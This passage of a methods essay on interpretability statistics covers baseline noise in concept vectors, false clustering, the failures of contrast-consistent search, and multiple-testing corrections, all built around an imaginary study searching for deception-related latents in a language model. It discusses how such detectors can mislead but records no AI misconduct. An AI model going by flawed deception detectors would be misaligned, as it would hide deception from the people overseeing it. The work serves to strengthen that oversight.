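where tr(Σ) is again the total variance of the activations within a condition. For one target prompt and 100 baseline words, this is tr(Σ)(1 + 1/100), or 1.01·tr(Σ). With 50 baseline words it is 1.02·tr(Σ), and with a million it would still be just above tr(Σ). About 99% of the squared noise in Lindsey's design comes from the target, so a longer word list would hardly help.

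By the same formula, the 20-against-20 design that Hahami and colleagues used for abstract concepts such as betrayal gives 0.10·tr(Σ), about a tenth of the squared noise of the 101-prompt design, with only 40 prompts. This assumes that prompts vary equally in both designs, but twenty freely written sentences about betrayal probably vary more than one template filled with different words, so the true advantage may be smaller. The study also used an average baseline for concrete concepts and an opposite one for abstract concepts, so a comparison of the two kinds of concept would partly reflect the difference in baseline.

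Researchers can easily overlook the noise in a single-prompt vector, because running the prompt again returns the same activation. The noise shows up only when they reword the prompt about bread. The target activation has no sampling error if the claim is only about the word "bread" in that template, but a claim about the concept of bread needs more prompts. Lindsey acknowledges that the vectors may carry meanings other than the intended one.

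*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives some evidence that part of what distinguishes a concept vector from the baseline is a general property of the word. Among its 500 concept vectors, one direction accounted for 18.4% of the variance. It was almost the same (cosine 0.97) as the direction separating the concepts whose injection the model, Gemma 3 27B, often detected from those it seldom detected. The first direction promoted words such as "facts" and "knowledge" and suppressed "confused" and "ambiguous". The model detected garlic in every trial and irony in none, and a baseline of average nouns can't separate the concept from such a property. Comparing garlic with other foods would remove more of that property.

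### Two contrasts that share a baseline

Suppose the imaginary team also writes 20 prompts about guilt and, to save work, compares them with the same 20 honest prompts. It now has two directions:

δ₁ = ā₁ − b̄

δ₂ = ā₂ − b̄

Here ā₁ is the mean activation on the deceptive prompts, ā₂ the mean on the guilt prompts and b̄ the mean on the honest ones. Assume that there is no real effect, so that all 60 activations come from one distribution. The chance errors in ā₁ and ā₂ are independent, but the error in b̄ enters both directions with the same sign. The expected dot product of δ₁ and δ₂ is therefore the expected squared error of b̄, which is tr(Σ)/m. Each direction has an expected squared length of tr(Σ)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing one by the other gives the approximate expected cosine:

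(1/m) / (1/n + 1/m) = n/(n + m)

For n = m = 20, the expected cosine is 0.5, so two directions that represent nothing would look closely related. Activations effectively vary in only about 10 dimensions at the token just before the answer, so the cosine in a single study would vary widely, typically between about 0.25 and 0.75. If the team compared its result with 0.016, the typical value for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, it would probably report that the model represents deception and guilt together. A study of ten emotions with one neutral baseline could similarly find that all ten are related and report a general emotion direction.

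The error can also make concepts look like opposites. If one contrast is deceptive minus honest and another is honest minus neutral, the honest mean is subtracted in the first and added in the second. With equal sample sizes and no real effect, the expected cosine between the two contrasts is about −0.5.

Using each condition as part of the baseline for the others also constrains how the resulting directions relate to one another. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) compared the mean activation for each of eight emotions with the average of the other seven means. These eight directions sum to zero whatever the data. If they have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine must be −1/7, or about −0.14. With two emotions, it would be −1.

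The single-word design mostly avoids this problem. With n = 1 and m = 100, the expected cosine from the shared baseline is only about 0.01. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports an average cosine of 0.032 between its concept vectors, so any effect of this kind is likely small. But the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.281, so a value of 0.3 between two unrelated words would be unremarkable. Random vectors would show that much spread if they varied in about 13 effective dimensions, which is within the range of 9 to 15 that Reblitz-Richardson measured at the same kind of token position in other models.

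The simplest remedy is to split the baseline. The team could compare the deceptive prompts with ten of the honest prompts and the guilt prompts with the other ten. The two directions would have no prompts in common, so their expected cosine would be zero if there were no effect. Splitting would raise the squared noise in each direction from 0.10·tr(Σ) to 0.15·tr(Σ), but averaging the dot product over many random splits recovers some of the precision. If baseline prompts are easy to write, the team could instead use many more of them. With 2,000, the shared error would contribute a cosine of only 0.01.

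Neither remedy removes a real difference that both contrasts share. If the honest baseline prompts are all factual questions while the deceptive and guilt prompts are stories, both directions contain the difference between stories and questions. Splitting the baseline doesn't remove this difference, because both halves consist of questions. The team needs different baseline prompts, such as stories about neither deception nor guilt.

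### What pairing cancels

How much noise matched pairs cancel depends on ρ, the correlation between the two activations in a pair, averaged over the dimensions in proportion to their variance. The expected squared noise in the difference of means falls from 2·tr(Σ)/n to

2·tr(Σ)·(1 − ρ)/n

If activations within a pair of prompts have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, 20 pairs give as precise an estimate of the difference of means as 200 unmatched prompts per condition. The gain comes from writing the prompts in each pair to share text. Sorting existing prompts into pairs afterwards does not improve precision, because it leaves the difference of means unchanged.

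Subtracting the baseline prompt's activations cancels only what the two prompts share. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives example pairs for several traits. For formality, one prompt asks for a professional email summarising quarterly performance, and the other asks for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The shared subject cancels, but differences in the medium, the reader and probably the length of the reply remain. For truthfulness, the pair contrasts an accurate summary of an event with made-up details about it, so the direction may partly represent inventing things on request.

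The baseline may differ from the target condition in an unintended way that isn't visible in the text. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) computed directions from correct minus wrong answers to the same questions, with 80 question pairs per direction. The model assigned higher probability to the correct answer in one set of questions and to the wrong answer in the other. Although the labels were right in both sets, the two directions pointed opposite ways in the projection the paper examined. The direction depended on which answer the model assigned higher probability, so a team that chose easy questions could mistake it for a representation of truth.

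Pairing also assumes that the property changes the activation in the same way for every topic. The policy sentences above were matched by topic, yet the difference between left and right in one group of topics was a poor predictor of the difference in another. Averaging over more topics reduces this variation, while matching each topic more carefully does not.

### Removing what varies in neutral text

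After subtracting the baseline, some studies also record activations on neutral texts, find the principal components that explain at least half of the variance in those activations, and remove those components from each direction. The rationale is that variation among neutral texts is unrelated to emotion. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) did this with nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral stories.

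Khan and colleagues report results with and without this step for two small Qwen2.5 models, using 12,810 neutral texts. They scored held-out texts along each emotion's direction and measured how often a text with the emotion outscored one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over layers and emotions, the step raised this figure from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger one. They also combined the emotions into a single direction from negative to positive and compared it with a direction from tweets labelled by sentiment. The step raised the cosine similarity between the two directions from 0.076 to 0.717 in the smaller model and from 0.166 to 0.664 in the larger one. A researcher could therefore conclude from the same data that emotion and sentiment are almost unrelated or closely aligned, depending on whether they applied the step.

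The size of the change probably has little to do with neutral meaning. At the layers the study used for its sentiment comparisons, a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variance among neutral texts, so the step removed only that direction. Reblitz-Richardson found a similarly dominant coordinate in a larger Qwen2.5 model. A component with that much variance can dominate both the scores and the cosines, so removing it helps regardless of what it represents.

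The step did not improve classifiers trained to predict sentiment from the eight emotion scores. On tweets, their accuracy fell slightly, from 88.7% to 88.0% in the smaller model and from 90.7% to 90.1% in the larger one. A trained classifier can already weight the eight scores so that the dominant component cancels, which may be why the step did not help. The step did improve steering. Before it, pushing activations along the emotion-based direction affected sentiment predictions less than pushing them along the strongest of 50 random directions, and afterwards it affected them more.

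Removing neutral components would be worth trying in the deception study, provided the team reports results with and without this step. It would not correct for a badly chosen baseline. If all the deceptive prompts involve role-play and none of the neutral texts do, the removed components won't include role-play. The step can also delete part of the concept if neutral texts vary along the same direction.

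## Clustering activations without labels

The comparisons so far all start from labelled prompts, but labels such as "deceptive" can be hard to assign. Some researchers therefore look for structure in the activations first and name it afterwards. They then have to show both that the structure exists and that the name is accurate.

### Three methods

K-means sorts activations into k clusters, where the researcher chooses k. The algorithm picks k activations at random as starting centres and assigns every activation to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats the assigning and moving until no activation changes cluster. This reduces the total squared distance between activations and their centres, but different starting points can lead to different clusters.

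Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Researchers often plot the first two or three components and look for groups, or split the activations into two groups at the midpoint of the first component.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is more specialised. Burns and colleagues proposed it as a way to find out what a model knows without telling the method any correct answers. It needs a set of yes/no questions, each written out twice, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The researcher records an activation for each version and then rescales the "Yes" and "No" activations separately so that each group has mean zero. Otherwise, the method could just detect which word comes last. Next, the researcher trains a linear probe p, which turns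 an activation into a number between 0 and 1, to minimise the sum over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small if the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small if either number is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The probe's final answer to a question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), rounded to yes or no.

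None of the three methods determines which group is the "true" or "deceptive" one. Researchers usually pick whichever assignment gives an accuracy above 50%, which raises the chance level. On 20 questions, random answers would score 59% on average after this step.

### Are there any clusters?

K-means returns k clusters whether or not the data contain any. Suppose activations vary along a single direction in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and k-means splits them at the middle. The two halves have averages of about +0.80 and −0.80. The standard deviation within each half is only about 0.60, so the averages are about 2.65 of these standard deviations apart. With ten points in each half, a t-test gives t = 2.65 × √(10/2), or about 5.9, and a p-value of about 0.00001. The effect size of 2.65 is far larger than the deception latent's 1.4, even though the data contain only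 one group.

Adding dimensions does not remove this problem. The best two-cluster split of a single bell-shaped cloud cuts across its longest axis, so the same calculation applies along the first principal component. In a small sample, k-means can also find, among many possible cuts, one that happens to suit those particular points, which makes the apparent separation even larger.

The t-test fails because its p-value is valid only if the groups were fixed before anyone looked at the data. Here, k-means used the data to choose groups that were far apart. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, demonstrated the problem on 2,000 simulated data sets of 100 points with no structure. They split each data set into three clusters, and standard tests for a difference between clusters gave far too many small p-values. The error is common in biology, where researchers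 cluster cells by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the clusters. An interpretability team makes the same mistake when it clusters prompts and then looks for the latents that distinguish the clusters, and it also faces the selection problem of testing thousands of latents.

The team would still get false positives if it clustered half of its prompts, assigned each remaining prompt to the nearest cluster and ran the test only on that second half. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) show this in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. In the bell-curve example, new points above the cut join the upper group and new points below it join the lower group, so the new groups are again about 2.65 standard deviations apart. Held-out assignment helps only if the team tests something that played no part in the assignment, such as whether the new prompts in one cluster are more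 often deceptive according to independent labels.

### Valid tests for clusters

Gao and colleagues used selective inference to develop a valid test for hierarchical clustering, which builds clusters by repeatedly merging the two most similar ones. Chen and Witten extended the test to k-means. The test's p-value is the probability of a gap between the cluster centres at least as large as the observed one, counting only data sets that would have led the algorithm to the same clusters. Chen and Witten compute it by moving the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centres and finding the distances at which k-means would still return the same clusters.

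In one of Chen and Witten's simulated examples, which did contain real groups, the centres were 4.37 apart, and k-means returned the same clusters at any distance above 3.59. The p-value is the chance of a distance above 4.37 given that it is above 3.59. If each cluster had ten points, like the simulated groups, this would be about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Without the condition it would be about 2 × 10⁻²¹, so the condition makes the evidence much weaker, though the difference is still significant. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) provides a version of the test for one variable at a time, which is closer to testing whether a particular latent differs between clusters.

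These tests would be hard to apply to the deception study. The k-means version assumes that the noise is bell-shaped, independent across dimensions and equally large in all of them, with a known variance. Activations are far from meeting these assumptions, and 40 prompts are too few to estimate a correction. Data thinning, another approach, splits the noise in each data point to create two independent versions of the data, one for clustering and one for testing. It also generally requires knowing how the noise is distributed, and *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) concludes that such limitations make it difficult to use in practice.

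A one-cluster null model tests more directly whether there are clusters at all. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) describes SigClust, a test for data with more dimensions than samples. The researcher runs k-means with two clusters and computes the cluster index, which is the squared distance of the points from their cluster centres as a share of their squared distance from the overall mean. The next step is to simulate many data sets from a single bell-shaped cloud with variances similar to those of the real data, cluster each in the same way and count how often the index is as low as in the real data. Splitting a one-dimensional bell curve in half gives an index of 0.36 on average in large samples, so an index that low can occur without separate clusters.

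SigClust can still report false clusters and miss real ones. It tests only whether the data depart from a single bell-shaped distribution, so it could mistake one skewed or heavy-tailed cloud for two clusters. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) found that SigClust could not confirm a split between a few outliers and everything else. *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering* (2024) describes ClusterDE, a related method from biology that generates synthetic data resembling the real data but with only one cluster, then runs both the clustering and the later tests on the synthetic data. A team could do the same with activations, ideally using variances estimated from thousands of other prompts.

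Many researchers check stability by repeating the clustering on random subsets of the data to see whether the same prompts end up together. Clusters that fail this check are not worth naming, but passing it is only weak evidence that they are real. If a single cloud of points is much longer in one direction than in the others, k-means will split it across that direction nearly every time. This would probably happen in the small Qwen2.5 models that Khan and colleagues studied, where a single component dominated the variance at some layers.

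### Principal components with more dimensions than prompts

PCA can also be unreliable with small samples. *Sparse Principal Components Analysis* (2009) proves that the estimated first component does not converge to the true one if the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of samples. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) describes the estimate as no better than a random guess when the signal is weak.

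A standard formula shows how strong the signal has to be. Suppose that activations have variance 1 in each of p dimensions, plus extra variance ℓ along one direction. Let γ = p/n, where n is the total number of prompts. If ℓ is greater than √γ, the squared cosine between the estimated first component and that direction is approximately

(1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ)

and otherwise it is close to zero. Two equally large conditions that are s standard deviations apart add an extra variance of s²/4. With 40 prompts and 4,096 equally varying dimensions, the deceptive and honest prompts would have to be more than 6.4 standard deviations apart before the first component began to reflect the difference.

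Real activations effectively vary in far fewer dimensions. With 10 equal dimensions and a true separation of 2 standard deviations, the first component's cosine with the true direction would be about 0.77. The difference of means, which uses the labels, would have a cosine of 0.89. With 40 dimensions, the separation is at the threshold, so the first component is unreliable, while the difference of means still has a cosine of 0.71.

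The first principal component can be accurate even in a tiny sample if it has much more variance than all the others. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) proves this for a fixed number of samples and a growing number of dimensions, but the remaining components are then almost perpendicular to the true ones. This is of little help to a deception study, because the first component of a language model's activations may well reflect format or token position. Deception would more likely appear in one of the later, unreliable components.

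### What CCS finds

Collecting more prompts makes the first component more accurate, but does not make it represent the property of interest. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested this for all three methods. The case for CCS was that knowledge obeys a consistency rule that few other features in a model obey, so a probe trained to follow the rule should find knowledge. Their first theorem shows that the rule does not single out knowledge:

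1. Take any yes/no property of the questions and call it h, with a value of 1 or 0 for each question. It could be whether the question contains the letter z.
2. Define a probe that gives h for the "Yes" version of each question and 1 − h for the "No" version.
3. The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0.
4. The second term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.
5. The loss is a sum of squares and can't be negative, so this probe is optimal. Its final answer to each question is [h + 1 − (1 − h)]/2 = h.

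The probe thus detects whether the question contains a z, and its CCS loss is as low as that of a perfect truth detector. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that reversing any probe's answers on any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged.

Farquhar and colleagues note that such probes may not be linear and that training may not find them. The first caveat matters little in a small study, since a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of so few activations. With 20 questions, it could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero for about a million sets of answers, barring coincidences in the data. The rescaling rules out only the two sets in which every answer is the same. The set that CCS returns depends on the starting values and on which features are most prominent in the activations.

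### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested which features the methods find in practice on three models: T5-11B, a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and Chinchilla-70B. They ran CCS, PCA and k-means with 50 random seeds each, applying PCA and k-means to the difference between each question's two activations. They compared the results with untrained random probes and with logistic regression trained on the correct labels. The regression served as a ceiling, but they report its training accuracy, which can overstate how much information the activations contain.

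In the first experiment, the researchers used PCA, k-means and CCS to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With the original prompts, all three methods classified the reviews well from Chinchilla's activations. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means instead separated Banana from Shed with high accuracy. The CCS results split into two groups, and many of the 50 seeds separated the two words perfectly. Since the seeds differed only in the probe's starting values, a team that trained one probe could have reported either result.

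The second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The methods mostly recovered Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. For T5-FLAN-XXL, this required stating her opinion five times instead of once. The researchers caution that the probe may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than represent her opinion.

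The effect was weaker in other cases. On a topic-classification task, PCA and k-means still found the correct topic in Chinchilla despite the added words "Banana" and "Shed". In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the current text, but earlier examples showed that she avoids the answer "company" because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers for texts about companies, while PCA and k-means mostly still found the correct topic. The experiments show that these methods can find a distracting feature instead of the intended one, but not how often this happens with ordinary prompts.

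Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in later methods. Adding more consistency rules would exclude Banana and Shed but perhaps not Alice, because language models can simulate what other people believe, and a simulated person's beliefs can satisfy the same rules as the model's own knowledge.

### Removing the distraction

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that Banana affects the result because models also represent combinations of features. The word appears in both versions of a question, so its effect should cancel when one subtracts their activations. But if the model has a separate direction for "positive together with Banana", the difference between the two versions still depends on the added word.

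Their remedy is to average the activations of each question's two versions, which should remove the answer but keep the distraction. They cluster these averages and rescale the activations separately within each cluster before training the probe. In Mistral-7B, the method gave these average accuracies on prompts with distractions:

| Distraction | Probe | Standard rescaling | Rescaling by cluster | Logistic regression with labels |
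| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Rescaling by cluster closed more than half the gap to the labelled probe in three of the four cases. Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distraction from Alice's opinion than Farquhar and colleagues had, and could not replicate the experiment in which her opinion was implied. However, rescaling by cluster made no difference when the prompt asked for the answers of a careful Professor Smith. CCS accuracy was about 0.66 with the plain prompt and 0.76 with the professor, with or without clustering. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

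The method is also risky in small studies. Laurito and colleagues allowed clusters of only five questions. If yes and no are equally likely, there is a 6% chance that all five have the same correct answer, in which case rescaling within the cluster removes the difference the probe is meant to find.

Later work supports Farquhar and colleagues' prediction, at least for prominent distractions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several newer methods on political statements. Even when the prompt asked whether the statements were correct, the answers from all but one method matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Subtle distractions did much less harm. Adding differences in grammatical tense to a set of maths problems changed most methods' accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points. *LLM Probing with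 Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) recasts CCS so that it returns a set of perpendicular directions, each with a score for how well it satisfies the consistency rule. The scores can show that several features satisfy the rule, but the researcher still has to find out which one, if any, represents knowledge.

### How recent studies validate their clusters

The simplest way to validate clusters is to compare them with labels that the algorithm did not use. Wu and Varshney (2024), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, ran k-means on a model's activations to see whether they group by task. They scored the clusters using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the labels and about 0 for chance. The score for LLaMA 7B was 0.87, which is good evidence that the activations contain information about the task. That score may be too high, because they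 first applied t-SNE to the activations only in cases where it improved the result.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, also had labels for their benchmark of 500 prompts in each of 20 languages. They linked each prompt to those with the most similar SAE activations and searched the network for tightly connected groups. This k-nearest-neighbour method had an adjusted Rand index of 0.315, compared with 0.118 for k-means. In a separate test with 200 prompts in each of 17 languages, the method scored only 0.024 with the same default settings and split the prompts into 271 clusters. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the drop to the smaller amount of data. If so, the method's advantage on 10,000 prompts is weak evidence of how it would perform on 40.

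They also looked for latents that are more active in one group of prompts than in the others. Their appendix says they ran this test for each cluster, which would mean using the same data to define the clusters and to test for differences between them. Correcting for the number of latents would not fix that. Elsewhere, they say the test compares prompts grouped by their known labels, which would avoid the problem. The latents they kept were more active on prompts from the right category than on random prompts, which is a better check if those prompts are new.

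In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) set out to classify the steps in a model's reasoning, for which no labels exist. They trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents on the average activations of 430,122 sentences from reasoning transcripts. An SAE with so few latents works much like a clustering method. A language model then named each category. To test stability, they trained a 15-latent SAE five times with different seeds and matched the latents between runs. On average, 93.3% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7, which they contrast with about 30% for large SAEs.

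That figure is less impressive than it looks, because they also report cosines consistently near 1 between the directions of different categories. If so, even mismatched latents would pass a threshold of 0.7. Comparing the result with the rate for deliberately mismatched latents would show whether the test can distinguish matched latents from mismatched ones.

The check of the category names is more informative. A person who had not seen the language model's names wrote their own for 15 categories, and 8 matched exactly, 6 partly and 1 not at all. Where the names differed, the person's tended to describe the subject matter, such as calculating physical properties, while the language model's described a type of reasoning, such as applying known formulas. Either name seems to fit the sentences in these categories.

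Venhoff and colleagues also tested whether the categories are useful. They trained a steering direction for each one and used these directions to make base models reason more like versions trained to reason. In two model pairs, this closed about 77% of the gap in accuracy on maths problems, compared with 20% to 28% when they chose the category at random. The categories therefore capture differences that matter for steering. This doesn't show that they are separate clusters, since dividing a continuous range of reasoning steps into 15 regions could work just as well.

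## Selecting features from thousands of candidates

Once a team has two conditions, from either labels or clusters, it often searches an SAE's dictionary for latents that differ between them. In the imaginary deception study, testing all 32,768 latents at p < 0.05 would give up to about 1,638 false positives if none really differed.

Even if a few latents really differed, most of the findings would still be false. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives an example with 10,000 concepts, 100 of which really differ between two groups. At best, testing each concept at the 5% level finds all 100, but it also flags about 495 of the others by chance, so about 83% of the findings are false. If 50 latents in the deception study really differed and the team found them all, 97% of its findings would be false.

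### Counting the tests

The number of tests is often much larger than the number of latents in the dictionary. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with its own SAE, and the team could use a latent's value at the last token, its average over the prompt, or its highest value on any token. That makes 96 versions of the search and about 3.1 million tests. A team that ran only one version still has part of this problem if it chose that version after looking at the data, because different data would have led it to a different choice.

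Searches that don't involve SAEs can also require many comparisons. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, looked for the best of 1,089 candidate locations in the model and warns that any claim to have found the best one "inflates under selection". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this on a BERT language model with random weights, which can't have learned anything about sentiment. The paper correlated the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences with every combination of layer and principal component. Some of the correlations had p < 0.05, although the paper expects a standard correction to remove them.

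### Two error rates

Some corrections for multiple testing limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false finding. Others limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. If a study reports 100 latents and ten are false, it has made the kind of error that family-wise corrections are meant to prevent, but its results are consistent with a 10% target for the false discovery rate. A team that plans to build a lie detector on a single latent needs to limit the family-wise error rate, while a team that wants candidates for further experiments can limit the false discovery rate instead.

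The false discovery rate is an average over hypothetical repetitions of a study, so the share of false findings in any one study can be much higher. Limiting the rate for a full list of findings also doesn't limit it for a subset that the team picks afterwards. If the team reports 100 latents at a 10% rate and then writes its paper about the five whose top texts mention lying, all five could be false findings.

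Carlson recommends a compromise, which is to limit the probability of k or more false findings, for a small k such as 5.

### Three corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 32,768 latents, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.0000015. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, however the latents are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. With 20 prompts per condition and bell-shaped values, a latent needs a Cohen's d of about 1.8 to pass. The deception latent fails because its d is 1.4. If the team counted all 3.1 million tests, the required d would rise to about 2.3.

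The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate to a target q:

1. Sort the p-values of all m latents from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest p-value with k × q/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is no greater than this threshold, and report the k latents with the smallest p-values.

The procedure in effect compares the number of latents that pass a threshold with the number that would pass by chance. The deception latent has a p-value of 0.00008, and chance alone would give about 2.6 latents with p-values that small. With a 10% target, the latent passes if at least 27 latents have p-values that small, since 2.6 is just under a tenth of 27, but it fails if it is the only one.

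The standard guarantee of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure requires tests that are independent or positively related in a particular way. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which applied the procedure to groups of neurons, mentions the independence assumption. Carlson avoids the procedure because latents in one dictionary are related in complicated ways. A stricter version holds under any dependence, but with 32,768 tests it divides the target false discovery rate by about 11.

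A permutation test can instead measure how large the biggest chance difference usually is. The team shuffles the 40 labels, recomputes d for every latent and keeps only the largest absolute value. It repeats this 10,000 times. A latent passes if the absolute value of its real d is larger than 95% of these maxima. Shuffling the labels leaves the activations unchanged, so 50 latents that nearly always fire together count as roughly one test. The team can also take the maximum over every layer and pooling method it tried, as *Readable, Faithful, Used* did over its 1,089 locations. If the data consists of matched pairs, the team should swap labels only within pairs.

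Carlson used a related resampling method on a survey experiment in which some people had read an explanation of inflation. The data consisted of 758 written answers and 5,420 latents that fired on at least one of them. A Bonferroni correction identified 97 latents that differed between the groups, and resampling identified 106. Allowing up to four false findings, with at most a 5% chance of more, raised the number to 162. In a second experiment with 673 answers, Bonferroni and resampling each identified three latents, and the looser standard identified 17. Changing the error standard thus affected the results much more than changing the procedure.

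A latent can pass a correction for multiple tests without being specific to the concept being studied. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compare groups of prompts with a rank-sum test, which uses only the order of the values, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They keep latents that have an adjusted p-value below 0.001 and a Cohen's d above 0.3 and that meet two other thresholds. For five language families, this left 8,353 candidates. A language model then screened them for specificity and relevance, and kept 69. The rejected latents are not necessarily false findings. A latent that fires on accented letters could differ strongly between French and English prompts and pass any correction, but it would be misleading to call it a French latent.

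### Why 12 prompts per condition is the minimum

A permutation test has a smallest possible p-value, because there are only so many ways to assign the labels. With n prompts per condition, the number of assignments is

C(2n, n) = (2n)! / (n!·n!)

The strongest possible result is a latent whose value is higher on every deceptive prompt than on every honest one, or the reverse. With n prompts in each condition, there are C(2n, n) ways to label the prompts, and only two of them give complete separation, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/C(2n, n). Multiplying this by 32,768 gives the expected number of unrelated latents that separate the conditions completely by chance, assuming that each latent has a different value on every prompt.

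| Prompts per condition | Label assignments | Smallest p-value | Latents that separate the conditions by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 260 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00016 | 5 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000011 | 0.35 |
| 11 | 705,432 | 0.0000028 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 2,704,156 | 0.0000007 | 0.02 |

The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0000015, so no latent can pass with 11 prompts per condition, however strong the effect. With 12, a latent can pass if it separates the conditions completely. If the team counts all 3.1 million tests, the minimum rises to 15 prompts per condition.

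Pairing prompts usually makes an estimate more precise, but a permutation test then needs more prompts because labels can only be swapped within each pair. With n pairs there are 2ⁿ assignments, and the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ. If the 40 prompts in the imaginary study were 20 matched pairs, the smallest p-value would be 0.0000019 and no latent could pass. The team would need 21 pairs.

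With 10,000 random shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, which is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction over this dictionary. Passing requires at least 655,000 shuffles.

The other procedures have different minimums. With ten prompts per condition and a 5% target, Benjamini–Hochberg can pass latents if at least eight of them separate the conditions completely. The maximum-statistic test can in principle reach p < 0.05 with four prompts per condition, but with so few prompts, some latent will separate almost any shuffled labelling just as well. A t-test has no such minimum because it assumes a normal distribution and extrapolates to probabilities of about one in a million, which 20 prompts are too few to check.

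### Latents that rarely fire

The minimum of 12 assumes a latent that takes different values on different prompts. Most latents are zero on most prompts, and shuffling the labels of two prompts on which a latent is silent changes nothing. Suppose that a latent fires on k of the 40 prompts, all of them deceptive. The two-sided p-value is then twice the probability that k prompts drawn at random all come from the same 20:

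2 × C(20, k) / C(40, k)

If a latent fires on only four prompts, its smallest possible p-value is 0.11, so it can't reach p < 0.05 even without a correction. With ten firings, the minimum falls to 0.0004. To pass the Bonferroni threshold, the latent has to fire on at least 15 of the 20 deceptive prompts and none of the honest ones. The strength of each firing doesn't affect the p-value.

When a small study searches thousands of latents, it is more likely to select broad latents than the specific ones deception researchers would most like to find, even when both really differ between deceptive and honest prompts. A latent that fires only on lies about money might appear in three of 20 deceptive prompts, while one for role-play or a formal tone could fire on nearly all of them.

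Dropping latents that rarely fire makes it easier for the others to pass, because the Bonferroni correction then divides by a smaller number. With 2,000 latents left, the threshold would be 0.000025, and a latent could pass with 13 firings. The filter must not use the labels. It could, for example, require a minimum number of firings across all 40 prompts. If the team instead dropped latents that fire equally often in both conditions and corrected only for the rest, it would be leaving most of the tests it had effectively run out of the correction.

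*Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) uses the same random-draw model to find latents that fire more often on one set of protein sequences than on another. It applies Benjamini–Hochberg with a target of 0.001 and keeps only latents that fire on at least 5% of the target sequences. With 20 deceptive prompts, 5% is one prompt, so this rule would exclude very little. The method also computes p-values with a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when a latent fires only a few times. For a latent that fires five times, all on deceptive prompts, the approximation would give a p-value of 0.018 instead of the exact 0.047.

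### Why the top latent looks better than it is

Ranking favours latents whose noise increases the measured difference. With 20 prompts per condition and 32,768 independent latents that have no real effect, the largest d would typically be about 1.5, slightly more than the deception latent's 1.4. Selecting the top-ranked latents also overstates real effects. If 50 latents each had a true d of 0.8, the largest measured value would be about 1.5.

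A stricter threshold makes the overstatement of effect sizes worse. With the Bonferroni correction, a latent needs a measured d of at least 1.8 to pass, so one with a true d of 1 passes only if noise adds at least 0.8. Its published effect size would then be at least 80% too high, even though the corrected p-value can be valid.

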